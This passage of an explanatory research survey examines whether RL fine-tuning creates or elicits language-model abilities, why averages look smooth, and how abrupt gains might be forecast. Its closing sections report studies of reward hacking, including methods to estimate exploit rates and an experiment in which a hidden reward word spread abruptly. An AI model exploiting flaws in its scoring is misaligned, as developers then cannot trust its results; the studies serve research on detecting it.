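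The survey also describes why reflection may appear suddenly. In several studies, training first improved basic skills while the model's answers got shorter. The answers then grew longer as the model learned to connect those skills through planning. Reflection could seem to appear suddenly once the model planned well enough to solve problems that way. These findings come from several models, so they don't establish how often DeepSeek's base model reflected before RL.

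### New abilities or rare ones?

The same question arises for every jump. RL could have created the ability, or it could have made a rare behaviour common.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* makes the best-known case for the second view. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems on one mathematics test than its RL-trained version. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning.

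*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and averaged a 23.5% success rate on a single attempt, so RL had made correct answers more reliable. But in another run, training for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even on a lenient measure meant to separate reasoning from formatting. Short runs may therefore understate what RL can do.

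Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@k does not rule out new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs of their training, the average pass rate on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

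After the same training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of the changes in both directions are due to chance, because a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues found better evidence of a real gain in a second experiment, where they trained only on problems that had been failed in all eight attempts and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. Training on such problems requires a method that, unlike GRPO, can learn from a group of failures.

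Supporters of the first view also point to longer training. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study that reported new abilities on letter puzzles its base model handled poorly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reports that prolonged training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores by 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% in mathematics. The larger gain on puzzles suggests that RL adds more where the starting model is weak. But these are average scores, which would also rise if the model only became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

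DELTA seems to settle the matter, because the starting model never succeeded, but its evidence has a statistical limit. If a model fails 128 independent attempts at one problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, since

1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 0.023

The failures across a whole family of puzzles are stronger evidence. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, and the same calculation puts its average success rate below about 0.023%. At that rate, training with 768 attempts per step would still produce a success every five or six steps on average. The test therefore shows that complete solutions were extremely rare at the start, but not that they were impossible.

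Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided part of this problem by controlling everything the model learned before RL. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules, one rule at a time. The RL task was to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, 256 tokens were too few to apply the rules one by one, so the model had to combine several into one step, which it had never seen in pre-training.

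Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It first became better at applying single rules, and combined steps began to appear more often only after about 5,000 rounds of training. By about 12,500 rounds, they were more common than single rules in its successful solutions. The share of problems it solved within 16 attempts rose gradually over this period, so a model can learn a new method without a sudden jump in performance.

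RL reliably produced the combined steps only when the pre-training data had included several reductions in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of reductions about the same but scattered them, RL failed to produce the same result. They conclude that the base model provided the components and RL combined them into a method.

They found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. On four levels of problems too long to solve one step at a time, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that the training had never shown or required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

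Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a practical definition for this dispute. They define elicitation as making a behaviour more reliable when the model could already produce it in a realistic number of attempts, and creation as making a behaviour achievable when it previously wasn't in practice. Softmax never assigns an output a probability of exactly zero, so asking whether a behaviour was strictly possible would tell us very little.

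They also show how elicitation alone could look like a jump. Suppose that RL includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and compare a rare good answer a with a common bad answer b. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty,

ln(q_a/q_b) = ln(p_a/p_b) + (r_a − r_b)/β

where p is an answer's probability before training, q its probability afterwards, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty. If the good answer starts out 1,000 times less likely and earns one more point of reward, a penalty of 0.2 leaves it with 13% of the probability that the two answers share. A penalty of 0.1 gives it 96%. A modest change in the settings has turned a rare answer into the usual one, although the model could produce it all along.

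The formula compares the end points of training under different penalties, so it doesn't describe the course of a single run. It also cannot explain the jump in DELTA, because Sun and colleagues used no such penalty. DELTA is closer to another case that Li and Liu describe, in which a model can reach the answer only through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Rewarding those steps makes the answer reachable, so on their account the partial credit is as responsible for the gain as RL itself.

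Under their definition, whether a jump counts as creation or elicitation also depends on how many times someone samples the starting model. If that model's true success rate on the HAS puzzles was 1 in 100,000, there would be an 88% chance that all 12,800 attempts failed, and the jump would then count as creation. Someone who sampled a million attempts would expect about ten successes and would call the same jump elicitation.

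## How can averages rise smoothly while single abilities jump?

An average over many problems can rise smoothly while single abilities jump, because the jumps come at different points in training and each one moves the average only a little. Abilities that all improve gradually can produce the same curve, so researchers can't tell from a smooth average whether single abilities jumped. How sudden a gain looks also depends on how researchers score it, and in RL fine-tuning the scoring rule also affects how the model learns.

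### How sudden a fitted sigmoid is

The sigmoid curves fitted to large RL runs are gentle. Write f for the share of its total gain that a model has made after C GPU-hours. The sigmoid formula then becomes

f/(1 − f) = (C/C_mid)^B

The left side is 1/9 at 10% of the gain and 9 at 90%, which is 81 times as much. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute. The most productive doubling of compute is the one centred on the midpoint, which adds this share of the total gain:

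(2^(B/2) − 1)/(2^(B/2) + 1)

The table applies both formulas to three of the curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted.

| Curve | Steepness (B) | Compute factor from 10% to 90% of the gain | Largest gain from one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 1.92 | 10 | 32% |
| 8 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 2.44 | 6 | 40% |
| Code, in the run on mathematics and code | 1.09 | 56 | 19% |

In the standard run, the fitted curve reaches 10% of its gain at about 810 GPU-hours and 90% at about 7,980. The team used 80 GPUs, so the rise between those points takes about 90 hours.

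On a linear compute axis, a sigmoid with a steepness above 1 rises fastest at

C = C_mid · ((B − 1)/(B + 1))^(1/B)

For the standard run, this formula gives the point near 1,400 GPU-hours mentioned earlier. Even there, 100 training steps add less than 4% of the total gain. Tests every 100 steps would show a steady climb, so the curve is S-shaped but has no jump.

The abrupt gains in narrow experiments are much steeper. In Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball experiment, the pass rate jumped around step 200 of a 300-step run. A sigmoid that went from 10% to 90% of its gain between steps 200 and 300 would have a steepness, B, of about 11. If the same 100-step rise had begun at step 2,000, B would be about 90, because it measures the rise relative to the compute already used.

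### Ten abilities with different thresholds

Suppose that each ability is either absent or complete, and that it switches on when compute reaches a threshold T. The average at compute C is then the share of abilities whose thresholds lie at or below C. If the logarithms of the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with its centre at ln C_mid and a scale of 1/B, that share is

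P(T ≤ C) = 1/(1 + e^(−B(ln C − ln C_mid))) = 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

This is exactly the sigmoid curve, rising from 0 to 100%, even though each ability appears instantly. The steepness B now describes how close together the thresholds are. With the standard run's values, about 72% of the thresholds would lie between 990 and 6,540 GPU-hours.

An invented example has ten abilities, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2. Their thresholds, spaced evenly through the logistic distribution, fall at 459, 840, 1,155, 1,468, 1,809, 2,211, 2,726, 3,464, 4,761 and 8,718 GPU-hours. The last column shows the average if all ten abilities instead follow the same gradual sigmoid.

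| GPU-hours | Abilities switched on | Average with ten jumps | Average with ten gradual rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 10% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 20% | 20.0% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 4,000 | 8 | 80% | 80.0% |
| 8,000 | 9 | 90% | 94.1% |
| 16,000 | 10 | 100% | 98.5% |

The two averages never differ by more than 5 points. With 1,000 abilities, each jump would move the average by 0.1 points, which is less than the sampling error in most tests.

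Results for each problem can distinguish the two cases. At 2,000 GPU-hours, with 16 attempts per problem, the model with jumps would get either 16 or 0 right on each problem, while the gradual model would get about 8. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

The argument depends on the thresholds being far enough apart. If 200 of 1,000 test problems required the same ability, and that ability appeared suddenly, the average would jump by 20 points. A smooth average is therefore evidence against a sudden gain in any ability that a large part of the test requires. It is weak evidence about abilities that only a few problems require.

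### What averages hide in real training

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes beneath smooth loss curves. Their method, POLCA, splits changes in the loss along different directions in parameter space, then groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways. In both synthetic arithmetic data and English text, they found groups with interpretable breakthroughs that the overall loss did not show. This shows that averaging can hide breakthroughs in a real network. The models were trained to predict text, however, so the result does not show how often this happens in RL.

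In RL fine-tuning, averages can also hide losses, as when the pass rate rises while pass@k falls. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes this pattern to interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes the model less likely to produce correct solutions to others. It found that the drop in pass@k between two points in training correlated strongly with a measure of this interference, though the correlation doesn't prove that interference caused the drop.

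New abilities can also be temporary. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, some problems that became solvable by the second epoch were unsolvable again by the twentieth. An ability can thus appear and disappear while the average pass rate hardly changes.

### Smooth averages and uneven tasks in EdgeBench

*EdgeBench* (July 2026), a ByteDance study, gives the clearest comparison of a smooth average with the uneven results behind it. The researchers gave five AI models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science, mathematics and games. Each model worked on each task for 12 hours, in three trials, and could submit its work for scoring along the way.

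The models in the study improved by reading feedback and their own earlier attempts, without any change to their weights, so the horizontal axis shows working time rather than training compute. The results are therefore only an analogy for RL fine-tuning.

For each model, the researchers averaged the best score so far over all 134 tasks. They then fitted the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues used, but started it at zero and replaced compute with working time. R² was at least 0.997 for every model. Some individual tasks showed small, steady gains, while others had long plateaus, abrupt breakthroughs or setbacks. The fit error fell steadily as they averaged over more tasks.

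In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, of which only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, when better calibration of a physical model raised one part of the score from 64 to 89. That part made up 30% of the task's total score, which rose by about 7 points, from 52.3 to 59.7. The same jump would raise an average over 134 tasks by about 0.06 points.

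The high R² is weaker evidence for this exact formula than it seems. A best-so-far score can never fall, which removes some of the unevenness. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for the sigmoid. A straight line against the logarithm of time had an error of 0.717. The threshold argument would produce one of the three alternatives, the log-probit curve, if the logarithms of the thresholds followed a normal distribution.

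A best-so-far score can also rise through luck, because more attempts give more chances of a good score. To test this, the researchers compared a continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best of the shorter runs averaged 36.1, so the model did benefit from its earlier work.

The study explains the sigmoid differently from the threshold argument. In its theory, each solved part of a task helps the model solve others. Progress is therefore fastest when the model has solved about half of the task, with plenty to build on and plenty left to do:

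dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

where x is the solved share, t is working time and β is the steepness. A task with only a few large parts still rises in steps, and averaging over tasks smooths them out. The derivation assumes that tasks reach their halfway points at about the same relative time and progress at similar speeds.

An appendix includes the caveat that widely differing midpoints could also produce a smooth S-shaped average. The fitted midpoint and steepness would then describe the mix of tasks rather than how the model learns any one of them. Fitting the average alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

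### Does the scoring method create the jump?

An older dispute about pre-training concerns another possible source of apparent jumps, the choice of measure. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly above a certain size or amount of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the measure used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match can show sharp jumps while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly.

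The long lists of moves in the previous section show the same effect. On a task with fifty independent steps, increasing the accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 0.5% to 61%. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes would show a smaller difference.

Both measures describe the same model accurately. Accuracy per step may be more useful for understanding learning, but for someone who needs the whole task finished, the system has gone from almost never working to usually working. That sharp rise is real for the user even if nothing sudden happened inside the model.

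*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a hidden score that grows steadily with the logarithm of scale, and a test that returns 1 when the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The test result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the score grows steadily. A stricter threshold can create a sharper jump.

Later work has found jumps that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at successive points in pre-training on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice tests. It replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Like accuracy, both began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. This is evidence of a real threshold, though improvement past it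 can still be gradual.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that jumps remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also criticizes the emergence score, the statistic behind the claim that most measures show no emergence. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, their emergence score would be 8.5, which is below the cutoff despite the 70-point jump between the last two.

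*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of the models' output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. One badly chosen measure would not explain why they all changed together, but large models may not behave the same way.

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, found further evidence that accuracy can be predictable on the right scale. They converted accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, to log-odds. The final values for models of different sizes then followed a power law, and the curves during pre-training had a common shape. But HellaSwag accuracy is an average over thousands of questions, so the result doesn't show that single abilities improve smoothly.

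Taken together, these studies suggest that scoring explains some of the jumps reported in pre-training but not all of them.

### A smooth rating for game-playing agents

The choice of measure can matter a lot in RL itself. In an October 2026 Google DeepMind study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained agents that were not language models from scratch on two video games, the shooting game Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. The agents' average return (total reward per game) was hard to extrapolate because the size of a reward doesn't track how much an agent has learned.

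The team therefore adapted the Elo rating from chess. Every agent played the same 1,024 versions of a game. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a version won that version, regardless of the margin. The team then calculated each agent's rating from the win rates between all pairs.

The best rating at each compute budget rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot, enough that the agent with more compute would win about 80% of the time, and 224 points in Craftax, where it would win about 78% of the time.

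Zheng and colleagues fitted the lines to budgets of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs. At 10^18, the errors in predicted ratings amounted to about 6 percentage points in win rate. At 10^19, agents in both games ended about 80 rating points below the forecast, or about 11 percentage points in win rate. The same kind of line for average return extrapolated worse in Starpilot and did not fit even the existing data well in Craftax.

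An Elo rating rises smoothly because it leaves out information about what each agent can do. It measures only how often one agent beats another in a particular group, so you can't tell from a rating of 2,000 whether an agent can find its way into Craftax's dungeon.

That skill developed unevenly. Up to 10^14 FLOPs, the agents improved mainly at fighting and rarely entered the dungeon. At 3 × 10^14 FLOPs, they had learned to enter it but had largely stopped fighting, which is optional on the first level. A smaller model overtook a larger one at this budget, then fell behind again at 10^15 FLOPs. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model benefited because the agents were replacing one skill with another.

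They present this as a case of a global trend hiding uneven local changes. However, the data for the Elo line begin at 10^15 FLOPs, and the swap happened below that, so the study doesn't show that Elo would have stayed on a straight line through the swap.

### When the score is also the training signal

In pre-training, the model learns from the probability it assigns to each token, so later replacing an exact-match score with a continuous one changes only the plot of its performance. In RL fine-tuning, the all-or-nothing score is often the reward itself, so changing it also changes what the model learns and when.

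In the fifty-step task, at 80% accuracy per step, only about 1 in 4,400 groups of 16 attempts contains a complete solution. At 90%, about 8% of groups do, and at 95%, about 72%. With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO therefore gets almost no training signal about the task at 80% accuracy and a great deal at 95%, though the model gets most steps right in both cases. Some of the delay before a jump can therefore be a real delay in learning, which plotting accuracy per step would not remove.

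Partial credit can shorten the delay by rewarding progress before the first complete solution, as it did in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a more practical case, in which a model had to repair the annotations a program uses to check that software is correct. At the start, only 3.1% of its solutions to held-out problems passed the check, and nearly all the early reward came from proving some of the required conditions. By the end of training, 68.8% passed, and the rate was still rising.

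This run alone doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward would have failed, because at a success rate of 3.1%, about 40% of groups of 16 would contain at least one complete solution. Sun and colleagues' comparison with an all-or-nothing reward is stronger evidence.

An all-or-nothing reward can also widen the gap between a model's average pass rate and its pass rate on the hardest problems. *POPE* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model keeps improving on problems it can already solve but stops learning from those where every attempt fails. Gains on the easier problems can then raise the average smoothly while the pass rate on the hardest ones stays at zero.

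## Can an abrupt gain be predicted before or during training?

Researchers can sometimes predict whether RL will teach a model a rare ability if they know how often the model already succeeds. It is harder to predict when the gain will happen. The best forecasts of timing come from small models or from settings where researchers could first study many similar runs.

### A puzzle world with known odds

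Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an abrupt gain can be predicted before training, using small language models and a simple text game. Obstacles block the exit of a room, and each comes with two tools, such as a key and a hammer for a locked chest. The key is the usual tool and works 80% of the time. In a small share of cases the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed rule.

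Suppose 5% of rules have changed. After k failures with the key, the chance that this is one of them is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2^k)

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last try, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π passes 0.8/1.8, or 44%. An ideal player uses the key twice and then switches.

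The team trained models with 10.7 million parameters from scratch on 9 million games played by scripted players. Generating the games let the team control how often an early switch to the second tool appeared in the training data. They used seven levels, ranging from a switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures to 1 in 23,000. They then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit. Each run used 102,400 attempts, in groups of 4, 16 or 64.

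Of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch for any of the nine test rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. A run "takes off" if it learns more than half of the rules. When the games showed the switch most often, 21 of 30 runs took off. When they showed it in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs did. RL made the switch even rarer in those 90 runs because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

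The nine rules share one pattern, which probably explains why a run learns them together. In one run, the model never tried the second tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers did not examine the models' internals to confirm this explanation. They also judged each run by its final state, so the sharp split is between runs and doesn't show how steep the rise was within a run.

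### Counting successful groups

A group of failures teaches GRPO nothing about the task, so the researchers counted the groups that should contain at least one success with the new action. Let q_i be the base model's chance of such a success in one attempt at problem i, N the group size, and r the number of times the run presents each problem. The expected number of successful groups is

D = Σ r · (1 − (1 − q_i)^N)

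where the sum runs over all the different problems. Everything in the formula is available before RL begins.

For example, 102,400 attempts make 6,400 groups of 16. If the chance of success is 0.00034 per attempt on every problem, a group contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99966^16, or 0.54%. Multiplying by 6,400 gives a D of about 35.

A curve fitted to 400 runs turns D into a chance of take-off:

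P = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

This gives a 10% chance of take-off at about 10 successful groups, 50% at about 35 and 90% at about 80. Small errors in D matter near the middle of the curve. For example, someone who estimated 70 successful groups when the true figure was 35 would forecast an 85% chance of take-off instead of 49%.

The number of successful attempts is a worse predictor. With the total fixed at 102,400 attempts and the switch at its most frequent, nine runs in ten took off when each group held 4 or 16 attempts, but only three in ten did at 64 attempts per group and one in ten at 256. A second success in the same group adds little, because the first already moves the group's update toward the new action.

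Large groups waste successes mainly when problems differ in difficulty. The table gives the expected number of successful groups for two invented sets of problems. In the first, every problem has a success chance of 0.00034. In the second, 1% of problems have a success chance of 0.034 and the rest have none, so the average is the same.

| Group size | Number of groups | D, equal chances | D, unequal chances |
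|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 34.8 | 33.1 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 34.7 | 27.2 |
| 256 | 400 | 33.4 | 4.0 |

When the chance of success differs between problems, only four of the groups of 256 are for problems where success is possible. Each of these four groups almost certainly contains several successes, but counts as one successful group. The puzzle world resembles this case because switching can help only where the rule has changed. If the rule has changed in 5% of problems, a run with 400 groups of 256 includes about 20 such problems.

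### More budget, repeats and restarts

RL often found a switch with a larger budget that it had never found with the original one. In a setting where the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, the researchers gave ten runs four times the original budget and another ten runs eight times. Fifteen of the 20 runs took off, and the curve gives 15.1. The 400 runs behind the curve appear to include these 20, so the match is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast made beforehand would be.

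Repeating problems also creates new chances of a successful group. With 400 problems and groups of 256 attempts, one run in ten took off when each problem appeared once, and all ten did when each appeared eight times. But the repeats also multiplied the number of attempts by eight. To control for this, the researchers kept the number of groups fixed in another test, using groups of 4. Six of 10 runs took off when each problem appeared once, 8 when it appeared eight times, and all 10 when it appeared 32 times, although the count predicts about 6 in every case. The formula uses the base model's success rate, but the success rate on a problem rises as the model trains on it, so the formula underestimates the number of successful groups when problems repeat.

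Starting over from the base model loses this progress. When the researchers spent a fixed budget on one long run, 9 of 10 runs took off. When they split the same budget into two, four or eight shorter runs, at least one took off in 7, 5 and 3 of 10 cases, respectively. The fitted curve implies a similar drop, from a 90% chance of take-off when a budget worth 80 successful groups goes to a single run to 56% when it is split into eight runs worth 10 each.

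Finally, they repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes to the training recipe, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original recipe. The count of successful groups predicted take-off better than counts of attempts or problems in every setting. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer raised the number of successful groups needed for take-off by a factor of two to three, and dividing advantages by the standard deviation raised it by about half. Model size, from 1.3 to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference.

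The figure of 35 is therefore specific to this game and this recipe. A single formula for all the recipes could predict the threshold for a setting between those already tested, but not for lower learning rates or new model sizes. The researchers also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model with 7 billion parameters. It won only 60% of games with the usual rules, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they could not run RL on it or test the count.

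### Estimating a success that almost never happens

The count is useful only if someone can estimate q. At a success rate of 0.00034, plain sampling takes about 29,000 attempts to collect ten successes, which is more than a quarter of the attempts in the whole RL run. The resulting estimate would still have a random error of about a third.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided the many attempts that plain sampling requires because they knew which action they were looking for. At each decision, they read off the model's probability of using the second tool and then leaving the room, and weighted it by the chance that the model had not switched earlier. They sampled only the other moves. If half of all attempts reach a decision where the model would choose the hammer with a probability of 0.00001, that decision adds 0.000005 to q. With plain sampling, that choice would occur on average once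 in 200,000 attempts.

Mathematics problems and programs have too many possible correct answers for this method. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tries a more general method, importance sampling, on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers began the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, then let the model continue. They weighted each exploit by how likely the model was to write that opening itself, relative to the source of the openings. If the model was 10,000 times less likely to write it, the exploit counted as 1/10,000.

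The estimates were far too low when exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the estimated rate was 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits came from ordinary-looking reasoning, which the chosen openings did not cover. Later, some estimates exceeded 100%.

Their trend was more useful. From the first two or three checkpoints, it separated all six cases in which exploits later became common from the ten in which they did not. But this mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other material, which is much easier than forecasting a single RL run. The training was also supervised, so the method remains untested in RL.

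### Which problems will improve?

Forecasts for single problems are even weaker. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied two 1.5-billion-parameter base models and 18 further-trained versions of them, most of which were trained with RL. The analysis covers competition problems that the base model solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts. There were 156 such problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 249 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

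A poor forecast could mean that the predictor is weak or that the gains are mostly chance. To separate the two, Duan divided the trained versions into halves and compared each problem's average gain in one half with its average gain in the other. If r is the correlation between the halves, the reliability of the average over all versions is

R = 2r/(1 + r)

and no predictor can be expected to correlate with that average more strongly than √R. A correlation of 0.67 between halves gives an R of 0.8 and a limit of 0.89. The limits were 0.89 and 0.90 for the two base models, so independent runs largely agree on which rarely solved problems improve.

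The best signals available before RL accounted for only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gain. The base model's pass rate had correlations of only 0.19 and 0.29 with the average gain, compared with 0.52 and 0.45 for the pass rate of a larger related model.

The gains of one existing trained version were a better predictor. The table shows how well each source predicted the gains of a version left out of the comparison.

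| Predictor | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of one version from another research group | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| All signals available before RL, combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Part of the advantage in the first row is artificial, because both sets of gains subtract the same estimate of the base model's pass rate, and an error in that estimate makes the two sets look more alike. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still above the alternatives. The two base models improved on largely different problems (their gains correlated at 0.25), so a developer could use this method only on a base model that someone has already trained with RL.

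The study also leaves out problems that the base model never solved in 256 attempts, which are the ones of most interest for abrupt gains. It measures improvement on each problem only at the end of training, so its results can't show whether the improvement was sudden.

### Forecasting the time of a rise

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives the most carefully tested forecasts of when an ability will appear. The models were two-layer networks trained, without RL, to predict the next token in an artificial language. The ability was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. After seeing A followed by B, the model should predict B when A appears again. Earlier research had shown that a simpler part of the network, which attends to the previous token, forms before induction does.

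Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The simpler component formed a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the run. Networks that formed the component earlier almost always gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss ordered the networks equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

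Howe used half of the networks to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, which contained the true time for all 15 of the others. Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs, where the interval contained the true time for all 10 wider networks and for 9 of 10 networks learning a different artificial language.

Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because the text contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer. The rule raised no false alarms on them. It failed in a third language, where looking back at the previous token was useful in itself. There, the component formed in all ten networks that could not learn induction, and the rule raised a false alarm for each. A revised rule that also required early signs of copying in the network's output raised no false alarms.

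Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the warning time. Across 80 runs, however, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign appeared, and a forecast range of 1.11 to 1.36 times that step was correct for all five new runs. For a warning at step 5,500, the forecast range is steps 6,105 to 7,480, which is not much narrower than the full spread among the original 30 networks.

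Forecasting an RL plateau this way would require a known early component of the ability, and for most abilities nobody has found one. Measuring false alarms would also require runs that are certain to fail. In Howe's experiments on small networks learning modular arithmetic, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because some runs that would never succeed showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their rise.

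### Steady weights and sudden scores

A language model's weights can change more steadily during RL than its scores. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's and kept only the strongest pattern in each matrix of differences, called the rank-1 part. Adding this part to the base model, scaled up to the size of the full change, recovered more than 99% of the gains from RL on average. The rank-1 part also changed almost linearly as accuracy rose, with an average R² of 0.914.

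Researchers have skipped part of the training by extrapolating a model's weights. In a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score over six tests was 46.3% after 40% of training. Extrapolating the weights from that point gave 53.3%, and the full run reached 53.4%. With GRPO, the same method raised the score from 45.3% to 49.4%, short of the full run's 51.5%. Extrapolating from only 10% of the way through the DAPO run gave 46.5%.

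The method takes a target accuracy as an input, and Cai and colleagues express that target relative to the fully trained model's accuracy. It therefore finds weights for a known accuracy and does not predict what accuracy training will reach. The models were already improving steadily when the extrapolation began, so the experiment doesn't test the method on a plateau.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found a similar regularity over the course of training. In their main example, more than 70% of the weights changed roughly linearly (R² above 0.7), and so did the log-probabilities of most tokens in a fixed set of texts. The pattern held across 13 combinations of model, data and method.

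An R² of 0.7 is weak evidence that a weight changed steadily, since a weight that jumped once halfway through the run and was otherwise constant would have an R² of 0.75. Extrapolation is a better test. Extending a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 improved scores on AIME 2024 up to about step 900, after which they worsened. Wang and colleagues alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 steps of extrapolation and reached in 180 training steps an accuracy that took ordinary RL 1,100.

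Their theory also suggests where steady movement should break down. Under simplifying assumptions, GRPO keeps pushing the weights in one direction, with a force proportional to

√(p/(1 − p))

where p is the pass rate. Between pass rates of 20% and 80%, this factor only ranges from 0.5 to 2. At 0.1% it is 0.03. A model on a plateau near zero should therefore hardly move at first, then speed up as successes accumulate. The published straight lines come from models that could already solve many of their problems.

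Steady change inside a model can also produce an abrupt gain in its score, as in the earlier example of a fifty-step task. If the log-odds of getting each step of the task right rise at a constant rate from 2 to 5 over 300 training steps, the chance of completing the whole task goes from 0.2% to 71%, while a forecaster who could measure the log-odds would see a straight line.

### Sudden reward hacking

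RL can make an unwanted behaviour common as abruptly as a useful one. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a deliberate, harmless example. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts that met a list of rules, and added a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The share of texts containing the word stayed near zero at first, then rose to about 50% in roughly 20 training steps and remained high.

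In a related experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run secretly rewarded a different word. Words that were rarer at the start took longer to spread.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before RL | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
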